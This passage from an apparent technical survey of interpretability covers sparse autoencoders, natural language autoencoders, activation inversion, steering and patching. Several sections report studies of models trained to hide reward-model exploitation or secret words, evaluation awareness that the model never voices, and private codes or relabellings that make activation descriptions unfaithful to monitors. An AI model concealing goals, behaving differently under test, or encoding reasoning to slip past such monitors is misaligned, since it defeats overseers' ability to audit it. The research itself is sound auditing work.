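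More reproducible features don't necessarily work better either. In Nelson and colleagues' tests on Pythia, allowing negative strengths gave the most reproducible features, but ordinary TopK SAEs scored higher on both intervention tests. One of these tests removes features by setting their strengths to zero, which may favor TopK because zero has a clearer meaning when strengths can't be negative.

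*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends treating SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition and testing each one by intervention. Removing the feature should remove its concept from the model's responses, activating it alone should produce the expected behavior, and neither edit should affect much else. A feature can pass all three tests even if another SAE training run would not have produced it.

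Claims that a feature is absent are much weaker. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that a complete list of features could help establish that a model will never lie. If a search of one dictionary finds no active feature for lying, the network may have none, or the SAE's training run may have missed it. Training more SAEs with other seeds and sizes makes a miss less likely but doesn't rule it out.

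Even a unique dictionary would not make every edit predictable, because later layers need not respond in proportion to an edit's strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks, depending on its strength. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer toward their own task but steer toward an unrelated one when added together. Testing two features separately, at one strength each, is therefore not enough, and researchers also have to test them at other strengths and in combination.

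## Translating activations into English and back

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation into a list of feature strengths, and somebody still has to work out what each feature means. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list with ordinary English. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from that description alone. The researchers work at Anthropic and have used NLAs to audit Claude models before release.

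### Training the pair

Both models start as copies of the target, the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the activation in place of one token's embedding. It generates a description of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It processes the description, and a learned linear map plus a constant converts its last-token state into a vector.

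All activations are scaled to length 1. Training minimizes the average squared error

L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is an activation, z is a description that the verbalizer samples for it, and R(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the smaller the error.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report quality as the fraction of variance explained:

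FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the mean squared error is 0.5 for the average and 0.15 for the reconstructor, the FVE is 0.7.

This loss doesn't require the text to be readable English. Plain copies of the target model wrote nonsense at first because they had never been given an activation in place of a word's embedding, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the FVE rose. The researchers therefore give both models a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This typically yields an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The reinforcement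 learning that follows penalizes the KL divergence between the verbalizer's current next-token probabilities and those it had after the warm start, which keeps the text close to its original style. The finished NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

### What the round trip tests

Suppose there are only two activations, equally common: (1, 0), from a recipe, and (0, 1), from a football report. Here are two NLAs for them:

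| | Description of (1, 0) | Description of (0, 1) | Vector rebuilt from "cooking" | Vector rebuilt from "football" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | "cooking" | "football" | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Swapped | "football" | "cooking" | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

Both have a loss of 0 and an FVE of 1, yet every description by the second one is false.

The same construction works for any NLA. Let π be a one-to-one code that turns each text into another text. Replace the verbalizer with one that writes π(z) wherever the old one wrote z, and replace the reconstructor with R′, which decodes the text before doing what R did. Then

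R′(π(z)) = R(π⁻¹(π(z))) = R(z)

Such a relabelling leaves every reconstruction and the loss unchanged. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can detect it, although someone who reads the new descriptions as plain English will form different beliefs.

A low loss shows that the descriptions distinguish between activations. If the verbalizer wrote "text" for both activations in the example, the reconstructor could do no better than the midpoint (½, ½), which gives an error of ½ each time and an FVE of 0. So the round trip tests whether the map from activations to descriptions is close to injective, but an injective map can still produce false descriptions.

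In practice, the warm start and the KL penalty discourage a swap because they tie words to their usual meanings. Whether the descriptions are true therefore depends heavily on the summaries Claude wrote at the beginning. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, tested this by training two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B. One had a normal warm start. For the other, they instructed Claude to make every statement about the text false. The normal NLA reached an FVE of 0.70 and the other reached 0.68. When Claude compared the trained NLAs' descriptions with the source texts, it judged 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims plausible, compared with 0.7% of the other's.

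Claude's false summaries nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, so this isn't a pure case of relabelling. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each normal summary, which is about that last word, still reached 0.67. The small true part of the false summaries may therefore account for most of their score.

Reinforcement learning removes some kinds of bad text. Zhang and Turner also added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start summary, and it disappeared from the descriptions in fewer than 100 of about 780 training steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false statement that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor, so training does not discourage it.

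### Identifying a state and explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) applies this problem to single sentences and distinguishes sufficiency from faithfulness. A description is sufficient if it contains enough to recover the activation, which is all that reconstruction measures. It is faithful if the role it attributes to the activation is the one the activation plays in producing the output.

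The main example is a description with two clauses. The first is an identifying clause, which locates the activation by listing words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". This list may be all the reconstructor needs. The second is a characterizing clause, which interprets what the state does, in this case as a decision to break bad news gently. If the reconstructor doesn't use the second clause, the score would stay the same if one deleted it or replaced it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

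Šekrst and Geld accept that characterizing words often change the reconstruction, but argue that these words get credit only for moving the vector closer to its target. A false clause therefore gets as much credit as a true one that moves the vector equally close.

They contrast this with an earlier Anthropic experiment that asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers had inferred that the model first represents Texas and then answers Austin. To check, they replaced the Texas feature with one for California, and the model answered Sacramento. A wrong account of what the model's internal state was doing would probably have failed that test.

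The argument shows that a good score can't certify a characterizing clause, but it doesn't show that such clauses are usually false. Šekrst and Geld still regard NLAs as useful for generating hypotheses. They want users to report identifying and characterizing content separately, publish the error rate on claims that can be checked, and test a sample of the characterizations by intervention. One easy test is to edit a characterizing clause and run the reconstructor again. If the reconstructed vector stays the same, the score never supported the clause. If the vector changes, one can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and see whether the behavior changes as the clause would imply.

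### Grounds for trusting the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic had already run tests of this kind, and they don't treat the reconstruction score as proof either. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activation at the line break. When the multiple was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded about half the time, and some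 of the other completions were odd.

The couplet changed as an English reader would expect, so "rabbit" and "mouse" had roughly their ordinary meanings there. The reconstruction score cannot provide this evidence. In the swapped NLA above, the football report's activation has the description "cooking". Editing that to "football" would push the model away from football and toward cooking, the opposite of what the reader would expect.

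The edit put the word "mouse" into the description, so it might simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere. To avoid this problem, another experiment used an edit that didn't name the desired output. Researchers asked the model for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewards even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, the model gave more odd numbers than when they steered with a random vector. But the underlying behavior was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

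In other cases, a different technique supported the descriptions. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model switched, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492, but the model ignored it and reported the correct sum, 491. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance, and an analysis of its SAE features supported this.

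The researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. They read the descriptions at 50 random tokens of each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. In 10 of 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. The rate rose when they steered the model toward awareness of testing and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same.

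Šekrst and Geld object that these results show only that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use. That state could be a belief about being tested, or it could reflect artificial wording or the format of a benchmark. Format alone is a weaker explanation for the steering result, because the steering vector came from comparing a prompt that included a test announcement with a matched prompt that didn't. But a model can represent the idea of a test without believing that one is under way. The objection matters most for hidden goals and deception in real models, because nobody has an independent record of what those models believe.

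Researchers can create such a record by training a model to hide something. One version of Claude Haiku 3.5 had learned from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which lists 52 biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to find the root cause of the model's odd behavior. With an NLA, the agent could succeed without the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. The choice of layer mattered a great deal, since an NLA for a layer just before the middle of the network produced descriptions that mentioned reward models and one for a later layer did not.

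*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) provides similar, independent evidence from models trained to conceal a secret word. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and gave the difference to an NLA. For most of the altered models, the NLA's description revealed the word.

### How often the claims are false

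NLA descriptions often contain fluent but false claims about the text the model was reading, which researchers call confabulations. In one example, the text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description is right that the passage is about someone's real name, but it gives the names Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell instead.

Claims about themes are more reliable than claims about details. Zhang and Turner quote Anthropic's accuracy figures for the Opus 4.6 NLA as 64% for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for specific details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighboring tokens, and they advise looking for repeated themes instead of relying on single statements. When they deleted claims one at a time, removing true ones hurt the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the pattern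 was too noisy to test any one claim. All these checks cover claims about the input text. Nobody knows whether claims about the model's reasoning are false more or less often.

Anthropic found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. But in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained NLAs for three smaller open models and saw unsupported claims and writing defects increase as the FVE rose. In the four NLAs that Anthropic has released for open models, the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of claims. An unsupported claim may still be right about the activation, for example if it concerns a word that the model expects next. The descriptions still conveyed the gist of the text well enough that a language model that saw only the description could pick the true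 continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured how much the reconstruction depends on each detail. The study changed 1,517 specific claims in a released NLA's descriptions to false alternatives, one at a time, and recomputed the reconstruction score after each change. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the unaltered descriptions scored 0.84. Changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 in only about 2% of cases. That is a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive. A similar check succeeded only 28% of the time at detecting a topic that the activations were known to encode.

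Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories whose true content was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the pair developed private codes, which are false wordings that the reconstruction depends on. This resembles the swapped example, but nobody built it in. With the original reconstructor, between 53% and 89% of the false wordings affected the result. When an independently trained reconstructor read the same text, that share fell to between 8% and 23%.

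Evidence of private codes in full-size NLAs is weaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their descriptions, shuffled the paragraphs and translated the text into French, and the FVE dropped only slightly. This is evidence against codes that depend on particular words or their order. These tests would not detect a code that swapped meanings, because "preparing food" would work as well as "cooking" if the reconstructor mapped both to football.

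Denamganaï asked whether a reader can use the descriptions to tell truth from falsehood. For each of 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B, a language model wrote a true account and rivals that changed one or two of its claims. Several kinds of monitor then ranked the accounts. A score of 0% means the monitor did no better than with a description of a different conversation, and 100% means it ranked them perfectly. For Qwen, monitors scored 58% to 74% at identifying which conversation an account belonged to. A language model reading the description scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma at separating the true account from its close rivals. The same language model scored 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself.

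Another test asked whether NLA descriptions would show that a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Denamganaï determined whether it had by running the model again without the hint. A linear probe could find the hint's influence in the activation, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. An NLA would be most useful for facts like this, because the transcript doesn't reveal them.

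### Descriptions that go beyond the input

Even a true description may reveal nothing about the model except its input text. Li and colleagues, whose reconstructions of text from hidden states were discussed earlier, tested whether this happens with two older methods, Patchscopes and LIT. Both insert activations into a second language model, which answers questions about them. Only LIT trains the second model for this task.

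The researchers first compared LIT and Patchscopes with a model that saw the input text and the question but no activations. The test used six sets of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LIT and the model without activations each answered 64% correctly, and Patchscopes answered 38%. So a good result on these questions is not evidence that the verbalizer read anything from the activations beyond the input text.

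The researchers then fine-tuned target models on biographies of invented people, which were not in the verbalizers' training data. When the invented facts followed stereotypes suggested by the names, LIT gave the right country for 72% of people. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. With entirely fictional names and attributes, both methods scored zero on every question, although the target model had learned the answers.

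More worryingly, a verbalizer can correctly state facts that the target model doesn't know. Li and colleagues trained a verbalizer, LIT, on fictional people and gave it activations from a target model that knew nothing about them. LIT still named the right country 12% of the time and the right food 45% of the time. Those answers must have come from LIT's own knowledge or from guessing.

Li and colleagues did not test NLAs, but the same concern applies, because an NLA's verbalizer is also a full language model with its own knowledge. In Anthropic's auditing test, the verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained traces of the fictional Oxford study. A description that names the study is good evidence that the audited model was trained on it, which the auditor needed to discover, but weaker evidence that the model was using that knowledge at the token in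 question.

### Changing what training rewards

Lek and colleagues propose a different reward for the verbalizer. They point out that a reward based on squared error gives no credit for some true and informative descriptions. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the description is "horizontal". This rules out two of the four candidates, but the remaining two average to zero, so any guess of length 1 has an expected squared error of 2, the same as without the description.

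Their method, Flow-NLA, models the whole distribution of activations that fit a description. It mixes the activation h with random noise ε, giving x = ah + bε with a² + b² = 1, and the reconstructor uses the description to help remove the noise. For example, if a = 0.6, b = 0.8 and x = (0.5, 0.5), the probability that the activation was (1, 0) is 36% without a description, and (0, 1) is just as likely. The description "horizontal" raises the probability of (1, 0) to 72%. The verbalizer's reward adds up how much the description helps over many noise levels.

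The table compares Flow-NLA with standard NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained themselves. "Unsupported" is the percentage of claims that the source text contradicts or doesn't support. "Questions" is the percentage of questions about the source that a language model answered correctly from the description alone.

| Target model | Unsupported, standard | Unsupported, Flow-NLA | Questions, standard | Questions, Flow-NLA |
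|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7 | 71.9 | 79.7 | 80.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8 | 60.8 | 84.2 | 83.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3 | 72.8 | 77.5 | 78.4 |

Writing defects also fell, from about 1.5 per description to fewer than one. But most claims are still unsupported, and the relabelling argument still applies to the new reward. If the noise-removing model first decodes the relabelled text, its predictions don't change. Flow-NLA rewards information that the standard loss ignores, but neither method directly rewards true descriptions.

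Scoring the text against the source can fix what its words mean. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) train a model to reconstruct the source text from a single activation. A separate model then answers questions using only that reconstruction, so a user can inspect the text behind each answer. After the initial training, they sample eight reconstructions per activation, score them on how well they preserve the gist, the details, and the names and numbers, and train the model to prefer high-scoring reconstructions to low-scoring ones. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a small Qwen model as the reader, this raised the average score for gist and detail from 0.389 to 0.624, compared with 0.492 for the best earlier method they tested. They did not compare it with an NLA.

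On one-sentence clinical summaries, the method invented a patient's name in 10% of cases, while three question-answering methods did so in 87% to 99%. The rate was already 6% before preference training, so the improvement came from reconstructing text. The method recovered the correct name only 3% of the time, so it mostly left names out. Preference training also reduced the share of correct answers about the patient's sex from 96% to 70%, no better than answering without any information, and made many reconstructions repetitive. Because the target is the source text, this approach can make descriptions of the input more accurate, but it doesn't check claims about what the model does with that input.

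Dingeto changes the model under study instead of the verbalizer. During training, small linear classifiers try to predict chosen facts from the model's activations, and their errors count toward the model's loss, so the model learns to keep those facts easy to read. In a test on Pythia-160M, the facts were whether particular words had appeared recently. The verbalizer's claims about these words were true 44% to 46% of the time, compared with about 6% for an ordinary model. Next-word prediction was almost unaffected.

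A newly trained probe was more reliable than the verbalizer. Given one true and one false claim from the verbalizer, the probe ranked the true one higher 96% of the time, compared with 82% for the ordinary model. Dingeto also replaced true words in the descriptions with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high, which removed about 87% of the usual score penalty for a false word. The probe still distinguished true from false 95% of the time, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

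This protection covers only facts someone chose in advance, and it has to be built in during training. For other words, the probe did no better than on an ordinary model. The model may also store the chosen facts without using them, since its behavior barely changed when Dingeto replaced the activations that contained them.

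## Inferring an internal state from the behaviour it causes

When a chatbot declines a request, someone might conclude that it judged the request harmful. This infers an internal state from an output, which is safe only if no other state would have led to the same output. The inference requires inverting the function from activations to outputs, which maps far more distinct inputs to the same result than the function from prompts to activations does.

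### Where states merge

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a state's coordinates, so it gives the same output for (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13). GPT-2 applies LayerNorm before every attention and MLP step and once more before it computes the logits. Adding 100 to every coordinate of a GPT-2 state at any layer therefore doesn't change the model's output. The extra 100 travels along the residual stream, but LayerNorm removes it before any component uses the state.

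Many newer models, including Llama, use root-mean-square normalization (RMSNorm), which keeps the mean but removes nearly all information about length. It divides a state by the square root of the average squared coordinate plus a tiny constant ε. The divisor is about 3.54 for (3, 4) and about 35.4 for (30, 40), so both become approximately (0.85, 1.13). With ε at 0.00001, the two results differ by less than one part in a million. Only very short vectors give a noticeably different result, such as (0.003, 0.004), which becomes (0.63, 0.84).

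Choosing the top token discards much more information. Suppose a model has two tokens and its logits are the two coordinates of the normalized state. The state (3, 4) gives the second token a probability of 57%, and (−1, 1) gives it 88%. A program that always takes the most probable token picks the second one in both cases. It does the same for every state whose second coordinate is larger than its first, which is half the plane.

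This is compatible with different prompts almost surely having different last-token states. Inside a layer, normalization works on a copy of the state, while the original continues along the residual stream. The last normalization has no such bypass, but it merges two states only if they line up in a special way, and the finitely many states that prompts produce almost surely don't. There are far more prompts than tokens, so picking a token does merge the states of real prompts. The chosen token therefore determines neither the state nor the prompt, even though the state can determine the prompt.

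Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, define the "behavioral null-space" of a set of states as all the vectors that can be added to any state in the set without changing the output. Under LayerNorm, it includes (100, 100, 100). RMSNorm gives a state and its double almost the same output, but the null-space doesn't capture this because no single vector doubles every state. Adding (3, 4) to the state (3, 4) changes almost nothing, but adding it to (−1, 1) gives (2, 5) and lowers the second token's probability from 88% to 69%. A list of null directions can therefore miss many of the states that share an output.

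### Whether any state produces the behavior

Someone may also start from an output that nobody has seen and ask whether any input would lead to it. This is the question of existence, and for continuous inputs the answer is usually yes. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, study layers of the form

g(x) = x + f(N(x))

where N is a normalization and f is any continuous function, such as attention or an MLP. They prove that g is surjective, so for every target y some x satisfies g(x) = y.

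The proof depends on N's outputs having limited length, so that f can add at most a fixed amount, M. In one dimension, with M = 1 and a target of 10, g(8) is at most 9 and g(12) is at least 11, so g must equal 10 somewhere in between because it is continuous. In more dimensions, Jiang and Haghtalab use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that any continuous function from a closed ball into itself maps at least one point to itself. The function that sends x to y − f(N(x)) never outputs a vector longer than ‖y‖ + M, so it maps the closed ball of that radius into itself. At its fixed point, x = y − f(N(x)), so g(x) = x + f(N(x)) = y.

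The result holds for LayerNorm and RMSNorm and for any weights. A chain of surjective functions is surjective, so a stack of these layers can reach any combination of final states, at all positions at once. Normalization combined with a residual connection guarantees this, whereas attention and MLPs alone do not. For example, if an MLP uses ReLU and all its output weights for the first coordinate are positive, it can't push that coordinate below its constant term. Such weights occupy a region of positive volume, so Jiang and Haghtalab don't count two-layer MLPs as "almost always" surjective. They prove the same for ordinary softmax attention, but show that a simplified version without softmax is almost always surjective.

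Even if a model can reach every final state, some tokens may never have the highest logit. For example, if three tokens have unembedding rows 1, 3 and −1 in a one-dimensional model, their logits for a state x are x, 3x and −x, and the first is never the highest. Ignoring the last normalization, token i can have the highest logit if wᵢ · wᵢ is greater than wᵢ · wⱼ for every other token j, because a final state that points along wᵢ then gives it the highest logit.

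The inputs in this theorem are arbitrary vectors, and most vectors aren't the embedding of any token. Jiang and Haghtalab found input vectors for which GPT-2's last layer decodes to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article that was not in the model's training data. Those vectors need not correspond to any text. There are only finitely many prompts of limited length, so they can reach only finitely many of the infinitely many possible states.

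Generating text one step at a time further limits which outputs a prompt can produce, even if the prompt can consist of any vectors. Suppose the model outputs a vector b₁, takes it as its next input, and then outputs b₂. The residual connections carry b₁ through to b₂, and the layers add only a limited amount to it. So b₂ must lie within a fixed distance of b₁, whatever the prompt.

### Steering a model to states that no prompt reaches

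Researchers who want to know what an internal state does often create it by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations, usually at every position of one layer. A prompt that changes the model's behaviour in the same way as steering may not put the model in the same state.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered state is almost surely one that no prompt produces. The earlier toy model with nine two-token prompts shows why. Its states include 1.3 for the prompt aa, 1.6 for ab and 1.9 for ac. Steering by 0.5 moves the state for aa to 1.8, which no prompt produces. Steering by 0.3 instead moves it to 1.6, the state for ab, but only a few amounts produce a match, and a random amount almost surely isn't one of them.

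Real steering vectors aren't random. Researchers usually take the average state over prompts that have some property and subtract the average over prompts that lack it. Mishra and colleagues extend the proof to these vectors if each set contains at least two prompts. With one prompt in each, the vector would be the difference between two natural states, and adding it to the state for the prompt that lacks the property would give exactly the state for the prompt that has it. They also prove that if someone chooses a vector to force a match at one position, the states almost surely differ again at the next.

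They tried to invert steered states in three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, using SIPIT, the algorithm that recovers a prompt token by token. SIPIT recovered every prompt from the natural states but failed at the first token on the steered ones. It can try the entire vocabulary at that position, so the failure wasn't caused by stopping the search too early, but a longer prompt might still match at a later position. The nearest tokens mostly spelled out the original prompt, which led to the ordinary response without steering.

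Like the injectivity theorem, this one assumes real numbers and sets no minimum distance between states. The distances in the experiments were far from zero, and the results were similar for a model with 4-bit weights. Mishra and colleagues leave the general question of near matches to future work.

Different states can lead to the same output, so their further conclusion that no real prompt produces the steered behavior doesn't follow. For example, they placed up to 64 questions with steered answers before a new question to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. With 32 or 64 examples, the model often stopped refusing, as it does under steering, yet its states were farther from the steered ones than with no examples. Steering can therefore show that a behavior is possible without showing through which state a prompt would cause it.

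### Patching along a direction

Researchers also create states by activation patching. If copying an activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" makes the model answer Paris, the patched component probably carries information about the landmark. Patching a whole state inserts one the model has computed, but patching only part of it can create a state that neither input produces. For example, if the natural states fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Grant and colleagues measured shifts away from natural states for three common methods, including sparse autoencoders.

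To patch along a direction v of length 1, one changes the state h of the current run to

h + (v · h′ − v · h)v

where h′ is the state from the other run. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains v so that the patch produces the output that the researcher wants. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a direction can pass this test although the network never uses it.

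Two coordinates are enough to see how. Let the state be (1, 0) for one input and (−1, 0) for the other, and let the output equal the second coordinate. The first coordinate distinguishes the inputs but has no effect. The second would have an effect but never changes. These are the results of patching from (1, 0) into (−1, 0):

| What is patched | Resulting state | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
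| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | +1 |
| Direction (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |

The diagonal patch measures a difference in the first coordinate and writes part of it into the second. Makelov and colleagues call the result an interpretability illusion because the patch activates a dormant pathway instead of revealing one the model uses.

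Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 Small, on the earlier task of completing a sentence that mentions two people and repeats one of their names. Some attention heads pass on the position of the repeated name, and later heads use it to pick the other name. Earlier work had found that an MLP layer between these heads contributes little. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in that MLP layer and another in the residual stream, then measured how much patching each direction reduced the correct name's lead in the logits. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name is ahead on average.

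| What is patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction is the part that doesn't affect the MLP's output. For the residual stream direction, it is the part that doesn't affect the main heads reading from that position. Removing this part eliminates most of the MLP direction's effect, and patching the whole MLP slightly helps the correct name. Removing it barely changes the residual stream direction's effect. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which suggests that such directions depend little on what the MLP has learned.

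### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, object to both the test and the word "illusion". They use a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input x into three hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is x. The third value obviously carries the signal. But removing the disconnected part of the direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this keeps only 20% of the effect, so (0, 0, 1) would also count as an illusion by that test.

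This counterexample depends on the direction's length. Makelov and colleagues patch along directions of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. Rescaled to length 1, it keeps the whole effect, although Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger. The supposedly illusory direction in this network, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also passes the rescaled test, so the toy network provides little evidence for or against the test.

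Their broader argument doesn't depend on the counterexample. When inputs change, natural states can vary partly in dimensions that the next layer ignores, so a direction that follows this variation faithfully can have a disconnected part.

Wu and colleagues also doubt the experimental evidence. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that, because several components usually share a signal, three with effects of this size could together reverse the answer. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may not work for any other pair. The GPT-2 experiment on names doesn't have this flaw, since Makelov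 and colleagues tested its directions on new names and sentences.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how to describe the same facts. In the two-coordinate example, one can say either that the second coordinate is idle or that both diagonal directions are active, one adding 1 and the other subtracting 1. Every normal run fits both descriptions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but consider cancellation less likely because it would have to be almost exact and occur in many MLP layers. They also concede that their view treats MLPs and attention heads as meaningful units. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as evidence of "latent causal structure".

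### Comparing a part with the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) make part of the dispute measurable. They compare the effect of patching each learned direction with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place, which requires no training. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, as +1 and −1 add up to 0 in the table. So a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

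DAS in its usual form rewards larger effects, so it tends to find such parts. In one example with Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the whole state at one word of a movie review produced about 10% of the change that swapping the entire review would cause. Patching only the learned direction at the same word produced 86%, and most of that disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz held the attention weights fixed. At 4,300 of the 4,630 places where whole-state patching had no clear positive effect, DAS found a direction that did, though its effect was usually small. When they trained DAS to match the whole-state effect instead of maximizing its own, most of the excess disappeared.

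This is good evidence that a large learned effect can come from the training objective, but it doesn't identify the direction the network uses. In GPT-2, the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful also has a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%). In the toy network, (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same effect as the whole state, so it doesn't look unusual in this comparison. Tanyel and Ayvaz accept that calling an effect an illusion is still a matter of interpretation.

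Grant and colleagues instead add a training penalty that keeps patched states close to natural ones. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the divergence without making the patches less accurate. Closeness to natural states isn't a complete test either. Suppose the toy network's input is 1 and the patch comes from a run with input 5. Patching the third value gives (1, 0, 5), and patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1). No input produces either patched state, and both lead to an output of 5, as does the natural state (5, 0, 5). The first patch looks legitimate and the second suspect only if we have already decided to treat the three hidden values as separate parts.

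## Inferring a circuit or an algorithm from behaviour

Researchers often want to recover the whole procedure a network follows, not just one of its internal states. Behavior alone can't determine the procedure, because different procedures can give the same answer to every input. For example, the exclusive-or function (XOR) returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks whether A is 1 and B is 0, or B is 1 and A is 0.

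| A | B | A or B | A and B | First algorithm | A and not B | B and not A | Second algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who sees only the inputs and answers cannot tell the two apart. But their intermediate values differ, so Méloux and colleagues tested whether looking inside the network could distinguish them.

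### Counting every explanation of a small network

One research strategy, "where-then-what", is to look for a circuit, a subset of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then work out what each part of it computes. The other, "what-then-where", is to propose an algorithm and then look for neurons whose values correspond to its variables.

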